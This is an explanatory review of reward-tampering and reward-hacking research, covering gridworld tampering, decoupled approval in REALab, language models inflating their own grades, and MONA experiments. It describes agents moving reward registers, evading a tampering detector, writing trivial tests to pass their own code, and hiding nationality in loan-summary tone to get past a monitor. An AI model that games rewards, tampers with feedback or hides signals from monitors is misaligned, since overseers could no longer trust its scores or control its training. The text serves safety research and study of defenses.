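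Even when the assumptions hold, direct learning and counterfactual agents can have an incentive to seek information. Feedback affects their rewards only through their own later decisions, so it is useful to them only for what it reveals. In the grid this incentive is helpful because it sends the direct learning agent to the user. But learning one step sooner is worth 1 point in the example above, and the reward counts only rocks and diamonds, so it doesn't penalize rough treatment of the user. The guarantee prevents the agent from choosing which answer it learns, but doesn't restrict how it obtains that answer. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

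They suggest combining the designs. The agent would plan for what it might learn about the user's wishes, but ignore possible changes to the learning process itself. If its search for information became a problem, the user could replace the learning process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

None of these measures ensures that the agent sees the real grid. In another version, the agent sees only four tiles and can attach fake diamonds to its own view. It earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. The reward could instead depend on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, which account for the fakes it added. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

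### Where reward modeling falls in the ranking

The table shows how each design scores according to the user's wishes, again with one rock and one diamond. The two frozen cases are additions that follow from the same rules.

| Reward design | What the agent delivers | Value to the user per step |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen before the correction | Rock | −1 |
| Frozen after the correction | Diamond | 1 |
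| Changeable, standard agent | Both | 0 |
| Changeable, update-considering agent | Rock | −1 |
| Changeable, update-ignoring agent | Diamond | 1 |
| Direct learning | Diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual reward function | Diamond | 1 |

An approval-directed agent would also score 1 if its evaluator wanted diamonds and entered accurate ratings before the agent moved. It would beat three of these designs and tie with four. If the agent could instead overwrite its ratings, and spent its time doing so while the goal area stayed empty, it would score 0, beating two designs, tying with one and losing to four. Reward modeling's place in a safety ranking therefore depends on when the developers last update the reward function and on whether the agent plans around updates.

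Freezing the reward function early is as bad for the user here as letting the agent evade correction, even though an agent with a frozen function has no incentive to tamper with it. The best time to freeze can also be hard to identify if the user's wishes keep changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences. If the patient endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging patterns that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

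Everitt and colleagues deduced the behaviors they describe for rocks and diamonds by reasoning about optimal agents, not by observing training runs. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on related gridworlds and found that training widened the gap between the reward visible to the models and a hidden measure of safety, but their environments had no parameter tiles.

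The deductions also concern online learning, in which the agent keeps learning in the environment where its rewards are calculated. Many developers instead train offline, gathering data and learning from it in separate phases. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to apply to offline training in some form, but leave the details to later work. In the 2019 paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent with a fixed policy still acts as if it were maximizing its training reward. An agent that earned points by flipping parameters in training might therefore keep flipping them after deployment, when it no longer receives rewards.

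## Apple-gathering agents that can alter their own scores

The rocks and diamonds results come from reasoning about optimal agents, but Uesato and colleagues trained neural networks in a simulated 3D world where agents gather apples and can move the objects that store their ratings. In the late approval version of the database example, the agent tampers because tampering raises the rating given to that same act of tampering. Uesato and colleagues kept the late ratings and the unprotected record, and changed only which action each rating applied to.

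### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent always receives the true reward. In a *corrupt-feedback* Markov decision process, what it receives may be wrong. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, developed this version from a model of corrupted rewards by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Each step has four parts:

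1. In state $S_t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$ and sends the evaluator a query $K_t$.
2. The evaluator gives the true feedback, $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$.
3. The action changes the state to $S_{t+1}$.
4. A *corruption function* $c$ may alter the feedback on its way to the agent, which receives $c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$, or $\tilde{D}_{t+1}$ for short.

Kumar and colleagues use the true reward only to judge the agent's performance. For a personal assistant, they define corruption as the difference between the preferences a user reports and the ones the user would ideally have had before any manipulation. The same corruption function can therefore represent changes to a file or to the user's preferences.

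In approval training, the query specifies an action and $\delta$ is the evaluator's approval of it. The evaluator already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent can optimize myopically by picking whichever action has the highest approval now.

Nobody can design an agent that learns under every possible corruption function. If the record always shows the same number, for example, it contains no information about approval. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption is *additive* and *query-independent*:

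$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s.$$

Each state $s$ adds a fixed amount $c_s$ to any rating the agent receives there. For example, a button might add 10 points to the next rating. Pressing it changes the state and therefore the rating, but the bonus is 10 whichever action the evaluator was asked about.

### Why ordinary approval training rewards tampering

In ordinary approval training, the agent asks about the action it takes, so $K_t = A_t$. Substituting this into the corruption function gives

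$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, A_t) + c_{S_{t+1}}.$$

The next state and the bonus both depend on $A_t$. An agent that learns to maximize this number therefore maximizes approval plus corruption, as the late-approval agent did in the database example.

Uesato and colleagues also work out how large the bonus must be. Suppose one state adds $L$ to ratings and the others add nothing. If a bad action leads to that state more often than the best action does, by a probability of $\rho$, the agent prefers the bad action when

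$$L > \frac{\delta(\text{best}) - \delta(\text{bad})}{\rho}.$$

With an approval gap of 1 and $\rho = 0.2$, any bonus above 5 is enough. The agent doesn't need a reliable way to tamper if the bonus is large.

### Rating an action before, after or instead of taking it

There are three ways to arrange the rating and the action:

- **Approval after the action.** The agent acts, and the rating of that action reaches it through a world the action has already changed.
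- **Approval before the action.** A human scores each proposed action before the agent takes it, as in the forecast approval version of the database example. Developers could also have the agent do nothing when the score is too low.
- **Decoupled approval.** The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It executes one and asks for a rating of the other, and it learns only from that rating.

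When a human rates an action before the agent executes it, the action cannot alter the rating, but a persuasive proposal can still sway the human. This method is also slow. The approval agents in the apple experiments trained for roughly 100 million steps, which would take a human more than three years to rate at one action per second without a break.

Decoupled approval lets the evaluator answer the queries later. The executed action may still corrupt the rating, but the agent uses that rating to adjust the probability of the queried action. In a forum post introducing the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues called the method closely related to counterfactual oracles, which are likewise scored only on answers nobody reads.

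The evaluator usually can't see what the queried action would have led to, because the agent did something else. Decoupled approval is therefore foresight approval even when the rating is recorded late. For this reason, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) calls it a particularly pure form of feedback on the process rather than the outcome.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah pointed out that the method requires little understanding of tampering from the evaluator. If an assistant proposes rewriting the file that stores its ratings, the evaluator only has to notice that this wouldn't help the user, not that it would also corrupt the training data.

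### The proof, with a two-action check

In a policy gradient method, the agent has adjustable parameters $\theta$ that set the probability $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ of each action $k$ in state $s$. After a rating $\tilde{d}$, the decoupled version changes them by

$$\alpha \, \tilde{d} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the gradient points in the direction that makes the queried action more likely. A higher rating produces a larger step. Uesato and colleagues prove that, on average, corruption has no effect on this update. Leaving out $\alpha$, the average is

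$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathbb{E}\big[c(s', k, \delta(s,k)) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].
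\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the average update with corrupted ratings, where $s'$ is the next state. The next line uses the assumption that corruption only adds $c_{s'}$.

The next step separates the bonus from the gradient. This is valid because the bonus depends on the executed action, the gradient depends on the queried action, and the agent drew the two actions independently. In ordinary approval training, the executed and queried actions are the same, so the step fails.

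The last line follows because the average gradient is zero. The probabilities of all the actions always sum to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

What remains is the average update the agent would make from uncorrupted ratings.

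An example from the paper's appendix makes this easy to check. There are two actions, which we can call *work* and *tamper*. The evaluator's approval is 1 for work and 0 for tampering, and executing the tampering action adds 10 to the recorded rating. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of tampering, so that a positive update makes tampering more likely. If the agent currently picks each action half the time, the gradient is −0.5 when the query is work and +0.5 when it is tampering. The four combinations are equally likely:

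| Executed | Queried | Recorded rating | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

The average update is −0.25, so the agent moves toward work. Uncorrupted ratings give the same average, because half the updates are −0.5 and half are 0. In ordinary approval training, only the top and bottom rows can occur. Their average is +2.25, so the agent moves toward tampering.

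The executed and queried actions match in half of these cases, and they would match more often if the agent had a strong preference. The proof doesn't depend on how often they match, because an inflated rating for tampering is harmless as long as queries about work receive inflated ratings equally often.

The corruption makes learning noisier. Individual updates range from −5.5 to +5, with a standard deviation of about 3.7, or 15 times the size of the average update. With uncorrupted ratings, the standard deviation would be 0.25. The proof concerns only the average update, and Uesato and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn the best policy.

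In the database example, tampering replaced the rating with a 10 instead of adding 10 to it, so the corruption wasn't additive, but decoupling can still help. If tampering replaced the rating here, the updates in the table would be −0.5, 0, −5 and +5, which average −0.125. The direction is right, but the agent learns half as fast because half the ratings contain no information. Decoupling would therefore lead the agent in the database example back to work, provided that the damage to the record didn't last and some ratings got through intact. Late approval would then score 6 instead of 0, the same as the frozen reward model, but the evaluator would be rating proposed actions without seeing their results.

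### Actions that raise only their own ratings

The proof fails if an action is *self-aggrandizing*, meaning that taking it raises the recorded rating specifically for queries about that same action. An agent might alter the rating software so that it gives a high score to any proposal to alter the software. Or it might flatter an evaluator in a way that makes them rate flattery more highly, but not other actions.

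Suppose the bonus of 10 appears only when the agent executes the tampering action and also asks about it. The rating in the third row of the table then falls from 11 to 1, and the update becomes −0.5. The average update across the four rows is now +1, so even the decoupled agent moves toward tampering.

The outcome depends on the probability $p$ that the agent already tampers. A query about tampering has an average recorded rating of $10p$, while a query about work always gets 1. Training therefore tends to reduce tampering if $p$ starts below 0.1 and increase it if $p$ starts above 0.1. Ordinary approval training would encourage tampering whatever the value of $p$, because tampering would always get a recorded rating of 10.

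Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee may hold when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to later work. They consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, and say that it doesn't hold exactly in their 3D world either.

### An incentive without a causal path

Q-learning needs a further correction. It keeps a running estimate of each action's rating and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. When Uesato and colleagues applied plain decoupling to the two-action example, tampering had the higher estimate on almost every step, even though the choice of query had no effect on the bonus.

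This happens because the agent's policy changes during training. When it favors tampering, it is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so queries about tampering tend to coincide with inflated ratings. When the policy switches to work, the ratings lose this bonus, and the estimate for work drops because most queries are now about work.

The correction makes an update larger the less likely the agent was to ask that question, so that every action's estimate gets the same average weight. Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates. The corrected version favored work more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval Q-learning did so in none.

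This complicates the use of causal diagrams. The uncorrected algorithm learned to tamper, even though an analyst who treated the query as the decision would find no control incentive on the corrupted state. No directed path leads from the query through that state to the rating. A diagram describes what an agent would gain by influencing a variable if it maximizes the stated objective, but doesn't establish that a particular learning algorithm will maximize it.

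### Scores made of movable blocks

In ordinary simulators, agents cannot reach the channel that delivers their rewards, but in real systems they sometimes can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents reached evaluation settings and grading code.

REALab, the platform Kumar and colleagues built, stores feedback in *registers*, which are physical objects in the simulated world, and has no protected channel. The main type of register consists of two blocks, a base and an offset, and the stored value is the distance between them along one axis. The system records a rating by moving the offset block to the right distance from the base block's *original* position, but reads it by measuring from the base block's *current* position. The next rating therefore corrects any error the agent causes by pushing the offset block, whereas pushing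 the base block makes every later rating wrong by the same amount.

In the *Unlock Door* task, a large room contains small apples worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The results are averages over two seeds, or separate training runs, with 5,000 test episodes:

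| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the registers and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The ordinary approval agents gathered apples until their route brought them next to a register, then threw it or picked it up. Because they were optimized myopically, they had no reason to seek out registers, but they still had a reason to use one within reach.

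The agent trained on true rewards had nothing to gain from moving blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a rough measure of accidental tampering. Decoupling removed all tampering above that rate for the policy gradient agent and cut it from 20 percentage points to 6 for the Q-learning agent. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds, except for standard agents, whose rates varied by 20% across three seeds. Average returns differed by less than 1 between seeds, so the policy gradient agent's improvement from 13.4 to 13.7 is too small to mean much.

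Uesato and colleagues added a trained tampering detector that penalized the standard agent and ended suspicious episodes. The agent learned to evade the detector by moving both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

Another experiment used 1,000 small, randomly generated decision processes, each with ten states and four actions, in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy gradient agent earned at least 80% of its approver's return in all of them, while the ordinary approval agent reached that level in 35% of them.

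An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't always need decoupled feedback, however, because approval that steers it away from registers can be enough. In *Seek-Avoid*, another 3D task, the agent collects some objects and avoids others. Uesato and colleagues trained the approver for this task to avoid tampering, whereas the approver in Unlock Door had ignored it. All the approval agents then tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, whether or not their feedback was decoupled, compared with 68% for the standard agent.

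That might not hold for agents with more powerful actions. In the apple world, each action is a small movement, so an agent far from a register can't tamper with it in one step. But a single instruction to a capable subordinate program could start a long sequence that ends in tampering, so a myopic agent could alter the record from almost anywhere.

### An ideal evaluator and no reward model

The approval in these experiments came from a neural network, and no human rated anything. The network had been trained on true rewards in a version of the task where tampering was impossible. It could estimate the long-term value of any action and couldn't be persuaded or tired out. A real evaluator would have to imagine the effects of actions the agent never took, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder than judging visible results. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* found that approval may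 also be less useful when it has to be learned. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if the evaluator instead played out each action and scored the results, this could recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

The experiments also don't compare approval with reward modeling. The standard agent learned from the true reward function, whose output was written to a register the agent could move, rather than from a model of human feedback. Its return of 1.0 therefore doesn't show how an agent with a frozen reward model would have done. If the developers computed that model's output outside the simulated room, the agent would have no register to move, though it might still find behavior that the model overrated. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats the two methods as solutions to different problems: decoupled approval for reward tampering, and a frozen preference model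 for manipulation of a user's preferences.

Developers could in principle train a reward model on decoupled ratings, but the protection might fail if the agent planned ahead instead of optimizing myopically. The bonus cancels out only between actions in the same state. Some states would still have higher ratings for every action, and an agent that maximized the model's output over many steps could gain by moving to one of them.

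Shah was also concerned about lasting damage. REALab resets the blocks after each episode, so an agent can tamper by accident, get no reinforcement for it, and keep learning from sound feedback. If an action could permanently rewrite the reward function's source code, withholding reinforcement afterward would be too late. Shah thought the method might be more useful for a future system that reasons about its actions in advance, since such a system might never try tampering if it had no incentive to.

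### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2025) later tested a simpler form of decoupling in language models. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, each model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself in response to the same prompt, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

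When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. A version that received external rewards and didn't grade itself reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when self-grades set the reward and about 0.55 when they didn't. For arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was close to zero or negative when self-grades didn't affect the reward.

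The 0.55 that remained for summaries can't be a response to reward, since the grade didn't affect the reward. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the answers right, so tampering and useful work could coexist.

This problem was easier than the one in the apple world because Africa and Ting had an external score that the models couldn't influence, so they could disconnect the self-grade from the reward. Uesato and colleagues had to train agents on ratings that passed through a corruptible register. Both experiments removed only the incentive that comes from the training reward. Africa and Ting caution that a model with more awareness of its situation might inflate its grades anyway, because the grades could affect whether people trust it, deploy it or use its answers as future training data.

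## Approval from forecasts or outcomes in loan decisions, test writing and a camera task

An apple-gathering agent standing next to a register could corrupt its score with a single movement, but other kinds of cheating need preparation. For example, an agent that writes an exam and then takes it gains nothing from writing easy questions until it starts answering them. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an agent gets a high score in an unwanted way through two or more steps that work only in combination. Evaluators can easily miss this because each step may look harmless and an early step can weaken the checks on a later one.

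Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to remove the incentive for such plans even when the evaluator can't recognize them. MONA optimizes only the agent's current step, and the evaluator judges where that step is likely to lead. In two language-model tasks and a gridworld, MONA prevented hacking that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, but in one of the language-model tasks the hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes instead of forecasts.

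### The evaluator looks ahead and the training does not

In slightly simplified notation, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in state $s_i$ chooses the action

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big] \Big),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Because of the sum, training reinforces an action for the rewards that follow it, whether or not anyone understands how the action led to them. A MONA agent instead chooses

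$$a_i = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \big).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the evaluator expects each step to be useful.

The evaluator may spend weeks on a rating, hire researchers or listen to the agent's explanation, but she must not use what actually happened after the action. MONA is stricter here than Christiano's original proposal on Arbital, which allows the evaluator "the benefit of hindsight".

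Rating every step is not enough to make training myopic. In comments on a forum post introducing MONA, Rohin Shah, one of its designers, distinguished whether feedback concerns the process or the outcome from whether training passes rewards back to earlier steps. In the main experiments, MONA agents and ordinary reinforcement learning agents received the same feedback on each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

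### What the agent can gain by influencing

The paper's two causal influence diagrams contain the same chain of states, $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_T$. They differ in which rewards count when the agent chooses $a_i$:

- In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state has an arrow to its own reward, and every reward from $r_i$ to $r_T$ counts.
- In MONA, only the immediate reward $r_i^I$ and the approval $r_i^A$ count, and both have an arrow from $s_i$.

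The database example drew on Theorem 3.1 of the paper. Under that theorem, the MONA agent has control incentives only on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. The ordinary agent also has control incentives on every later state and reward.

The proof applies the path test. For the ordinary agent, the path $a_i \to s_i \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$ reaches a reward that counts, no matter how late step $j$ comes. For the MONA agent, every path from the action to something that counts goes through $s_i$ and then directly to the immediate reward or the approval. The action still affects later states and rewards, but no arrow leads from them to anything that counts.

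The paper uses $s_i$ in two ways. In the formulas for the objective, $s_i$ is the state in which the agent chooses an action, and that action leads to $s_{i+1}$. In the diagrams, $s_i$ is the action's immediate result. So the theorem removes only the agent's incentives to influence what happens after that result, and the agent still has an incentive to influence the result itself. The last line of the published proof also has a slip, since it excludes incentives for steps $j > M$ where the argument requires $j > i$.

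Since the incentive on $r_i^A$ remains, the persuasive pitch from the database example could still work on a MONA agent's evaluator. The theorem also depends on which arrows enter the approval node. If the approval depended on the next state, the diagram would need the arrow $s_{i+1} \to r_i^A$. The resulting path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to r_i^A$ would again give the agent a control incentive on $s_{i+1}$, even though its training still covered only one step.

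### Writing tests and then passing them

In the first experiment, the agent was Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which received programming problems in plain English. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

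The test score counted for a tenth as much as the program score. In an invented example, easy and thorough tests are equally correct, so both score 0.1, but the agent's program passes all the easy tests and only 70% of the thorough ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the total is 1.1 with easy tests and 0.8 with thorough ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning favors easy tests. MONA trains the first step on the test score alone, which is 0.1 either way, so the agent has no reason to make the tests easier or more thorough.

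Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA. The ordinary agents earned more reward, but their programs did worse on separate, well-made tests that neither group had seen. After about 500 training steps, one ordinary agent had to write a program to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Both kinds of agent had found the trick during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

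The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was already so good at these problems that training had little to improve. They believe this instruction subtly changed what the model tried during training, which may have affected the results.

MONA did not remove a cheat that fits into a single step, in which an agent writes a program that lists the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. Some agents did this, though the length penalty ultimately made it a poor strategy.

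### Blocking a camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. An agent that first blocks the camera's view with one box can push both into the hole. By the designers' standard, the second box is worth −1, which cancels out the first.

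The researchers calculated approval from a policy that already did the task properly. They varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which the agent adds up its rewards. The agent learned to block the camera with longer horizons, but not with a horizon of one step, which is MONA.

Adding random noise to the approval, to imitate a poor forecaster, made the one-step agent fail at the task more often. Even with a lot of noise, though, some longer horizon let the agent do well without blocking the camera. An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval.

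The safe horizon depends on how much work the hack requires. In a version with four boxes, blocking the camera took one, two or three of them. The more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps its easiest hack takes, so they would have to set the horizon conservatively. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring a higher reward. In a small decision problem in the paper, a one-step agent gets 91 and a two-step agent gets −91, because the path that looks best two steps ahead turns out badly later.

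To check whether MONA agents avoid hacks only because they rarely find them, the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick and pushed in a single box, so the training must have changed the incentive as well as what the agent happened to try. Still, this evaluator had an unusual advantage, since its approval came from a policy that already contained the right answer.

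A further experiment had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, but it was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, such as signaling their spending limits through their opening bids, but they settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA.

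### Loan summaries with a hidden signal

For the loan task, the researchers built a dataset in which nationality always predicted the label, but using it was forbidden. They labeled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random, so cash flow predicted the label 70% of the time. They then made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English.

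The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarized an application and then made a decision from its summary alone. A frozen copy of the model monitored the summary and penalized any allusion to nationality. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The designers preferred that score to a higher one because decisions that didn't use nationality were fairer.

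In all five runs with each method, the agents learned to avoid the monitor's penalty almost completely. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agents scored well above that, which should have been impossible without using nationality. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, keeping the correct answer the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

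The ordinary agents had hidden nationality in the tone of their summaries. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application described her as Welsh, but very little disposable income when it described her as English.

The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause this concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

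They also checked whether the two steps depended on each other by giving the agent's summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini and asking for a decision. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent. The summaries worked then because the original model already responded to a negative tone by rejecting the application. Later the agent interpreted its own summaries better than the frozen model did, so its two steps had become coordinated.

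### Replacing the forecast with an outcome

The early strategy shows how hacking can return under myopic training. In another version of the loan task, the researchers passed each summary to a frozen decision-maker, let it accept or reject the application, and used the result, rather than a language model's opinion of the summary, as the approval. They relate this method to the decoupled approval of the apple-gathering experiments.

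Training was still myopic, and a different model made the later decisions, so the agent couldn't coordinate with itself. But it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and changing the nationality changed the outcome, as before.

| Training | Source of the score that trains the summary | Does the tone reveal nationality? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The monitor, plus the reward for the later decision | Yes |
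| MONA | The monitor | No |
| MONA with outcome-based approval | The result of a frozen model's decision | Yes |

A neutral summary leads to an average result of at most 0.4. A summary with a revealing tone can lead to a higher average, because the frozen model rejects applicants whose summaries sound negative. Myopic training prevents the agent from optimizing beyond its current score, but here that score already includes the result of the next step. This is the path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to r_i^A$, where $s_{i+1}$ includes the frozen model's decision.

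In the database example, an evaluator could safely inspect the results as long as the agent had no access to her record. The loan agent had no such access, and the frozen decision-maker couldn't change to suit the agent. The problem was the scoring, which gave full marks for decisions based on nationality. If the correct answers had depended on cash flow alone, an agent would have had no use for a hidden signal about nationality. Outcome-based approval is therefore only as safe as the outcome measure, which the monitor's approval never depended on.

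Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the evaluator, not on its real consequences. They contrast this with the work of Liang and colleagues, who show evaluators simulated outcomes to reduce flattery within a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues expect foresight approval, combined with other defenses against single-step hacking, to be safer for future systems that far exceed human abilities.

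### Six ways to construct approval

Between a pure forecast and a pure outcome there are several intermediate arrangements. The paper lists six, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. *The evaluator predicts how she would finish the task herself.* She approves an action if it would help her do so. This is one of the safest options, but the agent can use only plans that she could complete.
2. *The evaluator predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.* She doesn't see what the agent does next. She can often recognize a good plan that she couldn't have made or carried out, so this allows more strategies. The main experiments used approval of this kind.
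3. *The evaluator relies on a stronger predictor.* She might open a prediction market or commission a research team. The agent's plans then have to make sense to the predictor, and she has to trust it.
4. *The evaluator finishes the task herself in a simulation or in reality, and uses the result.* The agent gains nothing from a hack that she would never complete. But it can nudge her into completing one without realizing it, as the loan agent did with the frozen decision-maker.
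5. *The agent finishes the task in a simulation.* If the simulation is perfect, the incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. If it isn't, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulation lacks.
6. *The agent finishes the task in the real environment.* If the evaluator then does the same calculations as ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA has no benefit left.

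The fourth arrangement is the first to use real or simulated outcomes, but the third can fail in the same way. Suppose the evaluator in the loan task asks a prediction market how much reward a summary will lead to. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that nobody wanted the agent to use nationality. The evaluator would then reinforce the hack because of the forecast. A forecast of the recorded reward reproduces any flaw in that reward. The evaluator might avoid this by asking instead for a forecast of how well the plan serves their purpose.

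A small amount of outcome information may be harmless. A commenter on the forum post asked how MONA would work for an agent that operates a computer, and worried that training would produce actions that only look good to the judges. Shah replied that an evaluator might mistakenly approve clicking on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, but would then approve going back and clicking the right link. He would also show the evaluator the immediate result of each click to prevent simple errors. This fits the theorem, because a MONA agent already has a control incentive on the immediate result of its action.

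### Approval learned from past runs

The evaluators in these experiments were either language models with fixed instructions or calculations based on a correct policy. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Nathan Heath tested an option between these two by replacing the exact approval in the camera task with approval that a program learned from examples.

For comparison, Heath used the results that the original researchers released with their code rather than repeating their long training runs. In those results, ordinary reinforcement learning led to hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behavior in 7.7%. MONA with exact approval led to hacking in 0.0% and the intended behavior in 99.9%.

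Heath's learned approval came from two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely it was that a move came from a run with the intended behavior, and the other how likely it was that the move came from a run with hacking. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained on this approval never hacked, but it showed the intended behavior in only 11.9% of episodes.

This agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the zero hacking rate may reflect weak training rather than safe approval. More training could bring back the intended behavior, the hacking or both. The classifiers also needed past runs in which someone had already identified the hacking, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it's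 supposed to work even when nobody can identify it.

### The cost of relying on foresight

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can discover a good strategy that nobody predicted, because training reinforces whatever leads to reward. A MONA agent gets no credit for later rewards that its evaluator failed to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which top players at first took for a blunder. An evaluator would probably have rated it low, and MONA would have had difficulty teaching it. In Go, this limitation would only be a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is flawed, it also excludes harmful strategies that nobody understands.

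Two theorems in the paper's appendix indicate how much reward a MONA agent has to give up. If the approval is the expected future reward under an expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would earn the most if the expert took over afterward. If the approval is the expected future reward under the best possible policy, the agent is optimal too. So a MONA agent can outperform the policy used to calculate its approval, but achieving more requires better forecasts.

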